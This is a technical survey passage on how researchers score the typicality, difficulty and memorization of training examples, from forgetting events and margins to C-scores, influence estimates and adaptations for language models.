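$$P[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S].$$

Adding or removing one example can make a result at most about 11% more likely when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and up to 148 times as likely when $\varepsilon=5$. Practical methods for neural networks usually also allow a tiny probability that the limit is exceeded.

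Private training caps each example's contribution to an update and adds random noise to the total. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 10. A thousand similar handwritten 3s that change the weights in the same direction contribute up to 1,000, so the network can still learn from them. A single unusual 3 contributes at most 1, which the noise hides.

Carlini and colleagues trained a series of networks with more and more noise. An example's score is the smallest privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ at which a network classifies it correctly, provided that at least 90% of the less private networks also do. This condition stops one lucky answer from deciding the score. A typical example has a low score because networks can learn it despite heavy noise.

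This is the only one of the five scores that checks the prediction against the recorded label. It also depends more directly than the others on how many similar examples the dataset contains. A clearly drawn 1 with a serif can score badly because there are few others like it. The main drawback is that the score requires a separate training run for every level of privacy, and each run is slower than normal because it limits the size of each example's gradient individually.

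### Two scores that Carlini and colleagues rejected

Carlini and colleagues also tried scoring each example by the size of its loss gradient with respect to a trained network's weights. The gradient's size shows how strongly training on that example would change the weights. They rejected this score because it varied greatly between trained networks. They also rejected the order in which a network learns its examples, because that order differed between architectures.

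Researchers have since returned to both ideas, but they now average gradients over several runs and use more elaborate records of learning. Most of the later scores are *difficulty scores*, designed to find useful, hard or mislabelled examples. Treating low difficulty as high typicality requires a further assumption, because an example can be easy either because it resembles many others or because it contains a shortcut, such as a background that only one class has.

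### Forgetting and margins

A network usually trains for many *epochs*, each a full pass through the training set in small batches. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted *forgetting events* during training. A forgetting event happens when the network classifies an example correctly at one check and wrongly at the next. The sequence wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right contains two forgetting events. An *unforgettable* example is one that the network learns at some point and never forgets. Examples that the network never learns count as forgotten infinitely often.

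Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up in a batch, because checking every example after every update would take too long. Their count of forgetting events is a lower limit, since it misses cases where the network forgets an example and relearns it between checks. The method needs only labels and a record of one full training run.

The counts were fairly stable across ten random seeds. The average correlation between two runs was 0.89, and the totals from two groups of five runs had a correlation of 0.98. When Toneva and colleagues shuffled the updates to see how much forgetting would occur by chance, the network forgot no example more than twice.

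The forgetting score can identify unusual examples, but it hardly distinguishes between typical ones. In MNIST, 55,012 of the 60,000 training images (nearly 92%) were unforgettable in all five runs that Toneva and colleagues compared, so they all score zero and the score cannot rank them by typicality. In CIFAR-10, the share was 31%.

The *area under the margin* gives a finer ranking. Just before a classifier computes probabilities, it has a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. The margin is the logit of the recorded class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is negative when the network's answer differs from the label. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, averaged it over $T$ epochs:

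$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z^{(t)}_y(x)-\max_{i\ne y}z^{(t)}_i(x)\Big).$$

When a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", updates from that picture push the network towards "dog", while updates from correctly labelled birds push it towards "bird". The network may eventually memorise the wrong label, but the picture's average margin over training still reflects the earlier conflict. For example, suppose the mislabelled bird has margins of −5, −3 and 2 over three epochs, and an ordinary picture of a dog has margins of 1, 4 and 7. By the third epoch, the network predicts the given label for both pictures, but the bird's margins average −2, whereas the dog's average 4.

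A negative average doesn't prove that the label is wrong. When Pleiss and colleagues mislabelled 40% of the images in CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images also had negative averages. To set a threshold, they move some of the training images into an invented extra class about as large as each real one, so that all the labels in it are wrong. They then treat any other image as mislabelled if its average is no higher than the 99th percentile of the averages in the invented class.

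Training stops at the first drop in the learning rate, about halfway through a normal run and before the network has memorised the hard examples. Images placed in the invented class cannot be assessed in that run, so a second half-run puts different images in that class. Together, the two half-runs take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

Stopping early matters because a finished network may have fitted nearly all its labels, right or wrong. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), networks ended up predicting 99–100% of the wrong labels in their training data. Checking for negative margins in the final features and checking for predictions that disagreed with the label then each found at most 7% of the errors. A different score, computed from the finished network alone, still separated right labels from wrong ones well, so a training history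 is helpful but not essential.

*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the *entropy* of a network's predictions during training. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. It falls steadily for correctly labelled images and stays fairly high for mislabelled ones. The paper's score, the *signed entropy integral*, combines the size of the entropy and its trend over training in one number.

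### Errors and gradients early in training

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted to find the important examples after only a few epochs. Their *GraNd* score (short for gradient norm) is the average length of an example's loss gradient with respect to the weights $w$:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla_{w}\,\ell_t(x,y)\rVert_2,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss at time $t$ and the average runs over separately trained networks. They proved that removing an example from an update changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a small gradient therefore has little effect on the others at that moment. A large gradient guarantees nothing, since it may cancel against the gradients of other examples.

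*EL2N* (error L2-norm) is a cheaper approximation that needs only the network's outputs. It is the average distance between the predicted probabilities $p$ and the label $y$, written as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for every other:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_t(x)-y\rVert_2.$$

For predictions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.37 if the recorded label is the first class and 1.16 if it is the third. The score is related to the length of the example's gradient because the gradient is a sum with one term per class, each multiplied by the error for that class. If the terms point in unrelated directions and are otherwise similar in size, the length of the sum depends mainly on the errors. Paul and colleagues found that the approximation became accurate after a few epochs.

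Early gradient lengths from a single run didn't work, which fits the instability that led Carlini and colleagues to reject gradient size. Paul and colleagues therefore had to average every score over ten training runs. For CIFAR-10 they typically computed EL2N at epoch 20 of 200, so the ten partial runs together took about as much compute as one full run.

The original paper also reported a much more surprising result, that GraNd could identify useful examples before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not reproduce this result and traced it to a software bug. When code tried to load the network from step 0, the library loaded the latest saved network instead, so the scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper.

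Kirsch also showed what GraNd mostly measures in an untrained network. For a simple one-layer classifier, the length of the gradient is

$$\lVert p-y\rVert_2\cdot\lVert x\rVert_2.$$

Before training, such a classifier gives each of ten classes a probability of roughly 0.1, so the first factor is about 0.95 for every image. Only the second factor varies. It is the Euclidean norm of the image's pixel values, which can be large without the image being unusual for its class. In deep networks on CIFAR-10, Kirsch found that the untrained GraNd score was strongly correlated with this norm, and that choosing training data by either one worked no better than choosing at random.

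### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, use gradients with respect to the image's pixels. At each of $K$ saved versions of the network, called *checkpoints*, they compute how much each pixel $i$ affects the logit of the image's class. If $S_{t,i}$ is that value at checkpoint $t$ and $\mu_i$ is its average over checkpoints, the score is

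$$\mathrm{VoG}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sqrt{\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_{t,i}-\mu_i)^2},$$

where $N$ is now the number of pixels. Despite the name, this averages standard deviations, not variances. A pixel whose effect is 1 at all three checkpoints adds nothing to the sum, while one whose effects are 0, 1 and 2 adds 0.82. A high score means that the network keeps changing which parts of the image it relies on.

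Agarwal and colleagues then subtract the average score of the image's class and divide by the standard deviation within that class. The resulting score shows whether a picture is unusual for a cat, but no longer whether cats are harder than ships. The last three checkpoints are enough for a stable ranking. The method also works on unlabelled images, because the network's predicted class can replace the recorded one.

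A ranking by this score can nearly reverse if the checkpoints come from too early in training. In the last three epochs, images with high scores had the highest error rates, as expected of atypical images. In the first three epochs, images with high scores had lower error rates, because the network was still changing mostly on the easy ones.

### Prediction depth

*Prediction depth* measures how many layers a network needs to reach its answer for a given image. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, take the embeddings of the training set at several layers, including the raw input and the final output. At each layer, they find the 30 training examples nearest to the image and take a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at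 every later layer.

If the votes from the input onwards are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog and the final answer is "dog", the depth is 3, counting the input as layer 0. The "dog" at layer 1 doesn't count because the vote changes back to "cat" at layer 2. Depth combines two ideas of typicality, since an example has a low depth if it has many neighbours of one class even in the early layers. Measuring it takes just one trained network, but requires storing and searching the embeddings of the whole training set at every chosen layer.

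Prediction depths agreed closely between random seeds. Across architectures, they agreed better between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a non-convolutional one, so prediction depth depends partly on the architecture.

Prediction depth compares the votes with the network's final answer, which may be wrong. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) found an image of a truck without a cabin that a network had classified as a ship at a very low depth. They display prediction depth beside two other measures: the share of an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space that have a different label, and the amount of disagreement among people who labelled the image. A wrong answer at a low depth can then alert the user to a pattern that the network relies on but people don't.

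### Requirements and noise

| Score | Sign of a typical example | Use of the recorded label | What the user must run or store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distance | large | in training only | one network and a search for every image |
| Holdout retraining | small change | in training only | one network, before and after further training on held-out data |
| Ensemble agreement | low divergence | in training only | several finished networks |
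| Confidence | high | in training only | several finished networks |
| Private training | low $\varepsilon$ | checks the answer | one network for each privacy level |
| Forgetting events | few | checks the answer | a record of one full run |
| Area under the margin | large | in the formula | logits from two half-runs |
| GraNd | small | in the formula | weight gradients from about ten short runs |
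| EL2N | small | in the formula | outputs from about ten short runs |
| Variance of gradients | small, late in training | optional | pixel gradients from about three checkpoints |
| Prediction depth | small | through the neighbours' labels | embeddings from many layers |

Even scores that need only one training run are more reliable when averaged over several. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by scores averaged over five copies at a time. A typical image's rank differed between groups of five by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among the 50,000 training images.

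When the dataset was split in half by score, 5% to 20% of the images fell in different halves for the two groups. Scores generally varied more between runs for difficult images than for easy ones. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a particular image is the most typical of its class, or among the ten least typical. Statements about large groups, such as the top and bottom tenths, are more reliable.

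### Scores for language models

These scores have to be adapted for language models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, while a language model produces text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and many answers may be acceptable. Training several large models just to score their data also takes a lot of compute. Most of the adapted scores therefore start from the probability that a single model assigns to each token of a reference answer.

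*ZPD Detector* (2026) uses the average loss per token. For an instruction $x$ and a reference answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, it is

$$-\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ln P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average loss is 0.34. Another common score, *perplexity*, is the exponential of the average loss, or 1.41 here. The two scores rank texts in the same order when both cover the same tokens. A high value may mean that the text is unusual, but a correct answer in slightly unexpected words also has a high value.

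Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, adapted five difficulty scores to *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing language model for a task. One is perplexity. Another, which they call confidence, is the geometric mean of the token probabilities (0.71 in the example above), averaged over the epochs of fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues' confidence uses the model's most probable answer, but this score uses the reference answer, so an example scores low when the model gives a high probability to a different answer.

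*Variability* is the standard deviation of the same quantity over the epochs. An answer with values of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 over three epochs has a confidence of 0.60 and a variability of 0.14. An answer with 0.6 in every epoch has the same confidence but a variability of 0. Pandia and colleagues adapted the variance of gradients to text by replacing the pixels with embeddings of the input words.

Their fifth score, *pointwise V-usable information*, compares two fine-tuned copies of a model. One copy sees the inputs and the other learns the answers with the inputs left blank. The score is

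$$\log_2 P_{\text{with input}}(y\mid x)-\log_2 P_{\text{without input}}(y).$$

If the input raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is 2 bits. If the input lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is −1 bit, and the example counts as difficult. Unlike perplexity, the score can separate answers that are merely common from answers that follow from the question.

Pandia and colleagues tested all five scores on three question-answering datasets, using two language models with seven and eight billion parameters. The scores are practical to compute at that size, but training on the hardest examples was often no better than training on randomly chosen ones.

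Some scores don't require a complete fine-tuning run. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) predicts memorisation from a sequence's loss under the original model and the drop in that loss after one training step. Some of the sequences that a model later memorised had a starting loss below 0.1 per token. The original model already gave each token in these sequences a probability of about 0.9, so memorised text is not always atypical.

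Carlini and colleagues rejected the order of learning as a measure for image classifiers, but it has reappeared in research on language model pretraining. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on a million individual tokens, each in its own context, and fits an S-shaped curve to each token's loss over training. The steep part of the curve marks when the model learned that token. The model learned different tokens at widely different stages of training, even though the average loss fell smoothly. A single learning time for a whole document could therefore hide large differences between its tokens.

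## Measurements that retrain networks with and without an example

Most of the scores described so far come from networks that trained on the examples they score. Such a network may classify an image correctly because it learned from many similar images, or because it fitted that one image. Holdout retraining distinguishes these cases only indirectly. The direct test is to train networks without the image and check whether they classify it correctly. If they do, the rest of the training data is enough to classify the image.

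### The consistency profile and the C-score

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, measure how much other data a network needs before it classifies an example correctly. The *consistency profile* of an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$C_n(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[P\big(f(x;\,D\setminus\{(x,y)\})=y\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is a random training set of $n$ examples and $f(x;D)$ is the answer of a network trained on $D$. The example itself is never in the training set. The *consistency score*, or *C-score*, is the average of the profile over the training-set sizes. The table shows invented profiles for three images at three sizes.

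| Image | 10% of the data | 50% | 90% | C-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Flat-topped 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 9 labelled as a 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last profile falls because every additional 9 in the training set makes the answer "3" less likely. Jiang and colleagues found real images like this in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Networks trained on 90% of the data were sometimes less accurate than chance on the lowest-ranked images, and more data made networks more likely to put ambiguous images in the wrong class. But a low C-score doesn't prove that a label is wrong, since a correctly labelled image with nothing similar in the dataset also scores low.

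Computing the profile directly is impossible in practice. For CIFAR-10, training 1,000 networks for each of 50,000 images at each of 50,000 training-set sizes would take 2.5 trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues trained 18,000 instead, with 2,000 at each of nine sizes from 10% to 90% of the data. They reused every network for all the images it hadn't trained on, so a network trained on 30% of CIFAR-10 contributes to the profiles of the other 35,000 images.

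At any single training-set size, many images have scores near 0 or 1, and averaging over sizes spreads the scores out. If there is only enough compute for one size, the best choice depends on the dataset. The size whose ranking came closest to that of the full C-score was 10% of the training data for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40% to 50% for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues chose 70% because harder datasets seemed to need larger training sets. They trained 2,000 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and scored each image with the roughly 600 networks that had not trained on it.

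C-scores also depend on the kind of network. On CIFAR-10, scores from one architecture had rank correlations above 0.91 with scores from three others, but all four were convolutional. Jiang and colleagues also looked for substitutes that take less compute than the C-score, and the best ones measure how quickly a network learns each image.

### Memorization and influence

The C-score uses only networks trained without the example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, compares them with networks trained with it. For a training procedure $A$ and a training set $S$, the *memorization score* of example $i$ is

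$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P_{h\sim A(S)}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big]-P_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}\big[h(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the training set without that example. The probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. If 95% of the networks trained with an image classify it correctly, and 15% of those trained without it do, its memorization score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80.

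*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) defines the *influence* of a training example on a test example as the increase in the share of networks that classify the test example correctly when the training example is included in the training set. If adding a flat-topped 3 to the training set raises the share of networks that correctly classify a flat-topped 3 in the test set from 45% to 70%, its influence on that image is 0.25. An example's memorization score is its influence on itself.

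The second term of the memorization score is one point on the consistency profile. Networks usually fit nearly all their training examples, so the first term is close to 1 and a low memorization score usually means that an example is well supported. The exceptions are training examples that networks can't fit. An image with an accuracy of 0.20 when it is in the training set and 0.15 when it isn't has a memorization score of 0.05. A plain image with accuracies of 1.00 and 0.95 has the same memorization score, but the C-score would separate the two.

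Feldman also shows that the average memorization score equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, so it is small for easy datasets. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, a 2025 paper, trained 100 networks per estimate and found average scores for one architecture of 0.01 on MNIST, 0.08 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.23 on CIFAR-10.

### Estimating the scores

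Estimating one example's memorization score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs without that example, so scoring every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take about 5 million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data and, for every image, compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, 4,000 on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 are trained on a given image and 1,200 aren't, so the standard error of its score is at most about 0.02.

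Each network trains on a random 70% of the training images, so the difference between networks trained with and without an image estimates the causal effect of including it. The effect is an average over these random subsets, for one architecture and one training procedure. It doesn't show which feature of the image is responsible.

Training on subsets also slightly changes what the estimate measures. Suppose an unusual image has one near-duplicate, and networks classify the image correctly only if they trained on at least one of the two. Its memorization score on the full dataset is 0, because the near-duplicate is always there, but the estimate from 70% subsets is 0.30, because the near-duplicate is missing 30% of the time.

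Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, checked this kind of estimate against actual removal. They removed 150 CIFAR-100 images one at a time and compared the results with an estimate from 250 networks, each trained on half the data. The rank correlation was 0.71. Some of the disagreement is probably noise from training only one network per removed image.

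Retraining only the final layer is much faster but misses most memorized images. Feldman and Zhang tried it on CIFAR-100, keeping the embedding from a network trained on every image. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 images had memorization scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The fixed embedding already placed the memorized images near others of their class, so leaving them out when retraining the final layer made little difference.

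### Why fitting rare examples can improve accuracy

Feldman argues that an accurate classifier may need to memorize, although machine-learning courses usually present memorization as the opposite of learning a general rule. He assumes that each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common, many are rare, and their frequencies aren't known in advance. He also assumes that a classifier often can't predict the label of a subpopulation until it has trained on a member, and that fitting one member improves its predictions for the others.

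Suppose there are 909 subpopulations that each make up 1/1,000 of all images, and 9,090 that each make up 1/100,000. A training set of 1,000 images will contain about 425 images that are the only one from their subpopulation. About 335 of these come from the more frequent subpopulations, and a classifier that gets all 335 of those subpopulations wrong loses about 33 percentage points of accuracy. Getting the subpopulations of the other 90 wrong loses less than 0.1 points in total. There is no way to tell from a single image which kind of subpopulation it came from, so a training procedure can't fit the 335 images without also fitting the other 90.

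Feldman's theorem makes this precise. For any training procedure,

$$\text{expected error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of unfitted single examples}),$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]},$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The quantity $\tau_1$ is the frequency one should expect of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in $n$ examples. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and failing to fit them costs about 7 percentage points.

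The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an image is the only one of its kind, its label is the best available evidence of its class, so a network should fit it even though some such labels will be wrong. When a clear 9 is labelled as a 3, however, thousands of other 9s show the correct label, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

The theorem assumes an idealised model, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. As indirect support, Feldman cites results from differentially private training, which limits memorization. Such training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on the more varied SVHN.

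### Removing the memorized examples

If the long-tail argument applies to real data, removing memorized examples should lower test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the training images had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, perhaps because the memorized images include mislabelled ones as well as useful rare ones.

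A more specific prediction is that individual memorized images help the network classify particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. They found 35 such pairs in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those depended on just one training image.

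Removing all 964 training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as removing 11,000 random images. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss. This is strong evidence that some memorized images improve accuracy on a few similar test images and have little effect on the rest.

Some of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. Feldman and Zhang report that influences above 0.4 almost always involved near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of these involved training and test images that looked alike but did not come from the same series.

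Removing poorly supported examples can also improve accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues removed the images with the lowest C-scores from SVHN, accuracy rose at first, then fell after about 10,000 removals. The lowest-ranked images were mostly mislabelled, and the next lowest were valid but rare. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

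### The MNIST result

Carlini and colleagues found that leaving out single MNIST images had no significant effect on predictions for individual test images. Feldman and Zhang's 35 MNIST pairs seem to contradict this. Chance is unlikely to explain the pairs, because with 4,000 networks an influence of 0.15 is many standard errors from zero.

The two results are compatible because the effects are rare and the experiments differ greatly in precision. Of MNIST's 600 million pairs of a training image and a test image, 35 passed the thresholds. Detecting an influence of 0.15 at three standard errors, on a test image that networks get right half the time, takes about 200 networks trained with the training image and 200 without it. Carlini and colleagues left out a different image for each network, so they couldn't average away the randomness of training for any one image. Their result shows that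 a typical MNIST image has no effect large enough for that design to detect, but a few unusual images can still matter.

### Support from the data or storage in the network

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue that the "memorization score" measures whether the rest of the dataset is enough to classify an image, not how much a network stores about the image, as the name suggests. Two odd images that resemble each other can therefore both get low scores even if the network has memorized both.

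As an alternative, they give every training image a second, random label and train an extra output layer to predict it from the network's embedding. Because the random label is unrelated to the image's content, the layer can succeed only if the embedding retains details specific to that image. On CIFAR-100, an image's accuracy on this task was stable across repeated estimates, but its correlation with the image's memorization score was only 0.08. This is reassuring for someone looking for typical examples, because they want examples that the rest of the data supports.

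The result complicates the long-tail argument, though. Becker and colleagues kept the images in the training set and penalised embeddings from which the extra layer could predict the random labels, whereas removing an image takes away everything a network could learn from it. The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but lowered it on CIFAR-100, partly because CIFAR-100 has near-duplicates in its training and test sets. On a version of ImageNet with few images in many classes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Storing details of individual images seems to help mainly where examples are scarce.

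An image's memorization score also depends on the other classes in the dataset. Kozal and colleagues measured memorization in the same ten CIFAR-100 classes using networks trained on 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes, and the scores rose with the number of classes. An image can therefore become less typical by this measure even when the image and its class stay the same.

### Cheaper estimates and larger models

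Several recent methods avoid training thousands of networks but make further assumptions. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) measures the effect of removal only for the hardest 5% of the training examples and assumes that the rest are hardly memorized. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses an example's average loss over all epochs of a single run. Kozal and colleagues record the point in training after which a network always classifies an example correctly. This correlated at 0.81 with their estimate from 250 networks, but much more weakly with the scores obtained by actually removing examples. The average loss and the point of learning both come from a network that trained on every example, so neither measures the effect of removing one.

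For language models, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured the share of a document's tokens that the model predicts correctly, instead of whether it predicts the correct label. They trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. The models had about 112 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

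Tables, multilingual pages and text in capital letters had the highest scores, up to about 0.65. A news report of a specific event scored 0.28, and near-identical articles generated from a template scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also had low scores, because the models predicted them badly even after training on them. A low score can mean that a document is either repetitive or barely learnable, so it isn't a reliable sign of typical text.

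*TRAP* (2026) trains only two models, each on a random half of the data. The difference between them is correct on average but very noisy for any one document. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) needs only saved checkpoints from one run. It compares the change in performance on texts the model has just trained on with the change on texts it never trains on. The estimate is causal only if performance on both groups would have followed the same trend without that training.

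*Hubble* (2025) trained pairs of models, at sizes of one and eight billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens and inserted selected texts into the data for one model of each pair. Comparing the two models shows the effect of the inserted texts, but it can't rank the rest of the data. *Position* (2026) concludes that most sequences in large-scale training leave no detectable trace and that verbatim memorization requires substantial repetition. A ranking of single documents might therefore contain little information, even with unlimited computing power.

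## Comparison studies: do the measures agree?

There are a dozen or more scores for finding the typical images in a dataset, from the distance to a cluster centre to the accuracy of networks trained without the image. If all the scores produce nearly the same ranking, the one that takes the least compute is enough. Otherwise, an image may be typical under one score and unusual under another. A few studies have checked whether the scores agree by computing several of them for the same images.

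### The five scores on four datasets

Carlini and colleagues compared their five scores in pairs on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found strong correlations overall. Ensemble agreement and confidence correlated most strongly, which is unsurprising because both come from the outputs of an ensemble.

Adversarial distance and holdout retraining also matched very closely on the three smaller datasets, although one alters the image and the other trains the network further. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both depend on how far the image is from the decision boundary. An adversarial attack moves the image across the boundary, while further training moves the boundary itself, and an image far from the boundary stays on the same side after a small movement of either. Holdout retraining could therefore replace adversarial distance for tasks such as translation.

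On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence instead. Carlini and colleagues think this is because ImageNet is much harder, so a network's confidence is a good indicator of how close an image is to the decision boundary. On MNIST, most images get a probability of 0.999 or higher, even when their labels are wrong, so confidence is a poor indicator of distance. But the ImageNet ensemble was also the only one that mixed different network designs, so either the harder dataset or the mixed ensemble could explain the change.

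Some of the agreement over a whole dataset comes from differences between classes. In Fashion-MNIST, holdout retraining ranks many shirts as poorly represented and almost none as well represented, while the reverse is true of trousers. In CIFAR-10, cats rank low and automobiles high. Two scores that agreed only on which classes are easy would still correlate over the whole dataset, even if they disagreed completely about which shirt is the most typical.

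Strongly correlated scores can also disagree about small groups of images. Carlini and colleagues combined adversarial distance with holdout retraining, and ensemble agreement with confidence. They then looked for images that were in the best-represented quarter by agreement and confidence but in the worse half by the other three scores. They call these images *memorized exceptions*, because a network must have learned them individually to be so confident about them. The exceptions in Fashion-MNIST include shirts that look like dresses or shorts, and sneakers that look like ankle boots. Another search, for images that score badly only under private training, found the 1s with serifs.

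### Cheap substitutes for the C-score

Jiang and colleagues wanted a substitute for the C-score that didn't require thousands of networks. An obvious candidate is *local density*, since an image with many similar images of its own class nearby should be easy to classify without training on it. One of their density scores is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,K(x_i,x),$$

where $K$ is a Gaussian kernel and $s_i$ is 1 if image $i$ has the same label as $x$ and −1 if it doesn't. They also tried counting only images of the same class, and counting all images equally. A fourth score, the *local outlier factor*, compares each image with its nearest neighbours to see how isolated it is. When they measured distance between raw pixels, none of the four had a useful rank correlation with the C-score:

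| Score from pixel distances | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| All images count equally | −0.064 | −0.098 |
| Only images of the same class count | −0.009 | 0.117 |
| Same class adds, other classes subtract | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| Local outlier factor, reversed | 0.103 | 0.151 |

The top row is relevant to the formal definitions because MMD-critic maximises the same quantity when it chooses its first prototype with a Gaussian kernel. An image can therefore be the best single representative of CIFAR-10 in pixel space without being easy for networks to classify. Pixel distances mostly reflect simple features such as a strong silhouette.

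Distances between embeddings worked better, but how well depended on how the score used labels. The version that adds for examples of the same class and subtracts for examples of other classes correlated best with the C-score, followed by the local outlier factor. The version that ignores labels did worst. Even the best version did not identify the groups of highly uniform images at the top of the C-score ranking.

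The best substitutes for the C-score measured how quickly a network learned each image. Jiang and colleagues averaged the probability the network assigned to the recorded label from the start of training up to a given epoch. On CIFAR-10, this average reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the C-score. The number of forgetting events did slightly worse and took more epochs to reach its best value, partly because a network can't forget an image it hasn't yet learned.

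Learning speed describes images in the training set, while the C-score describes images left out of it, so this result was not guaranteed. The two are probably linked because similar images change the weights in similar ways, so training on one helps the network learn the others. To test this, Jiang and colleagues divided the images into groups by C-score and trained a network on about 400 images from each group. High-scoring images normally far outnumber low-scoring ones. With equal numbers, the network learned the high-scoring images more slowly than before and the low-scoring ones faster, and many of the learning curves overlapped. The curves for the highest and lowest groups remained clearly separate, perhaps because the top images look alike while the bottom ones are unusual in many ways.

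Carlini and colleagues rejected learning order because it differed between architectures. However, Jiang and colleagues found that C-scores from a small Inception network agreed closely with learning speeds from ResNet-18. Both networks were convolutional, so this doesn't show that the order would be the same in a very different design. An average over many epochs is also steadier than the moment at which a network learns an image. Two rankings with a correlation of 0.9 still differ a lot, so both groups may have been describing similar data.

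### One main direction

Kwok and colleagues compared ten scores on CIFAR-10. Eight came from 40 runs of ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, and included average loss and accuracy over training, area under the margin, forgetting events, GraNd, EL2N and variance of gradients. The other two were the ensemble agreement and holdout retraining scores that Carlini and colleagues had published.

After averaging over runs, all the rank correlations were above 0.6. The lowest involved ensemble agreement, which came from different networks and doesn't use the recorded label.

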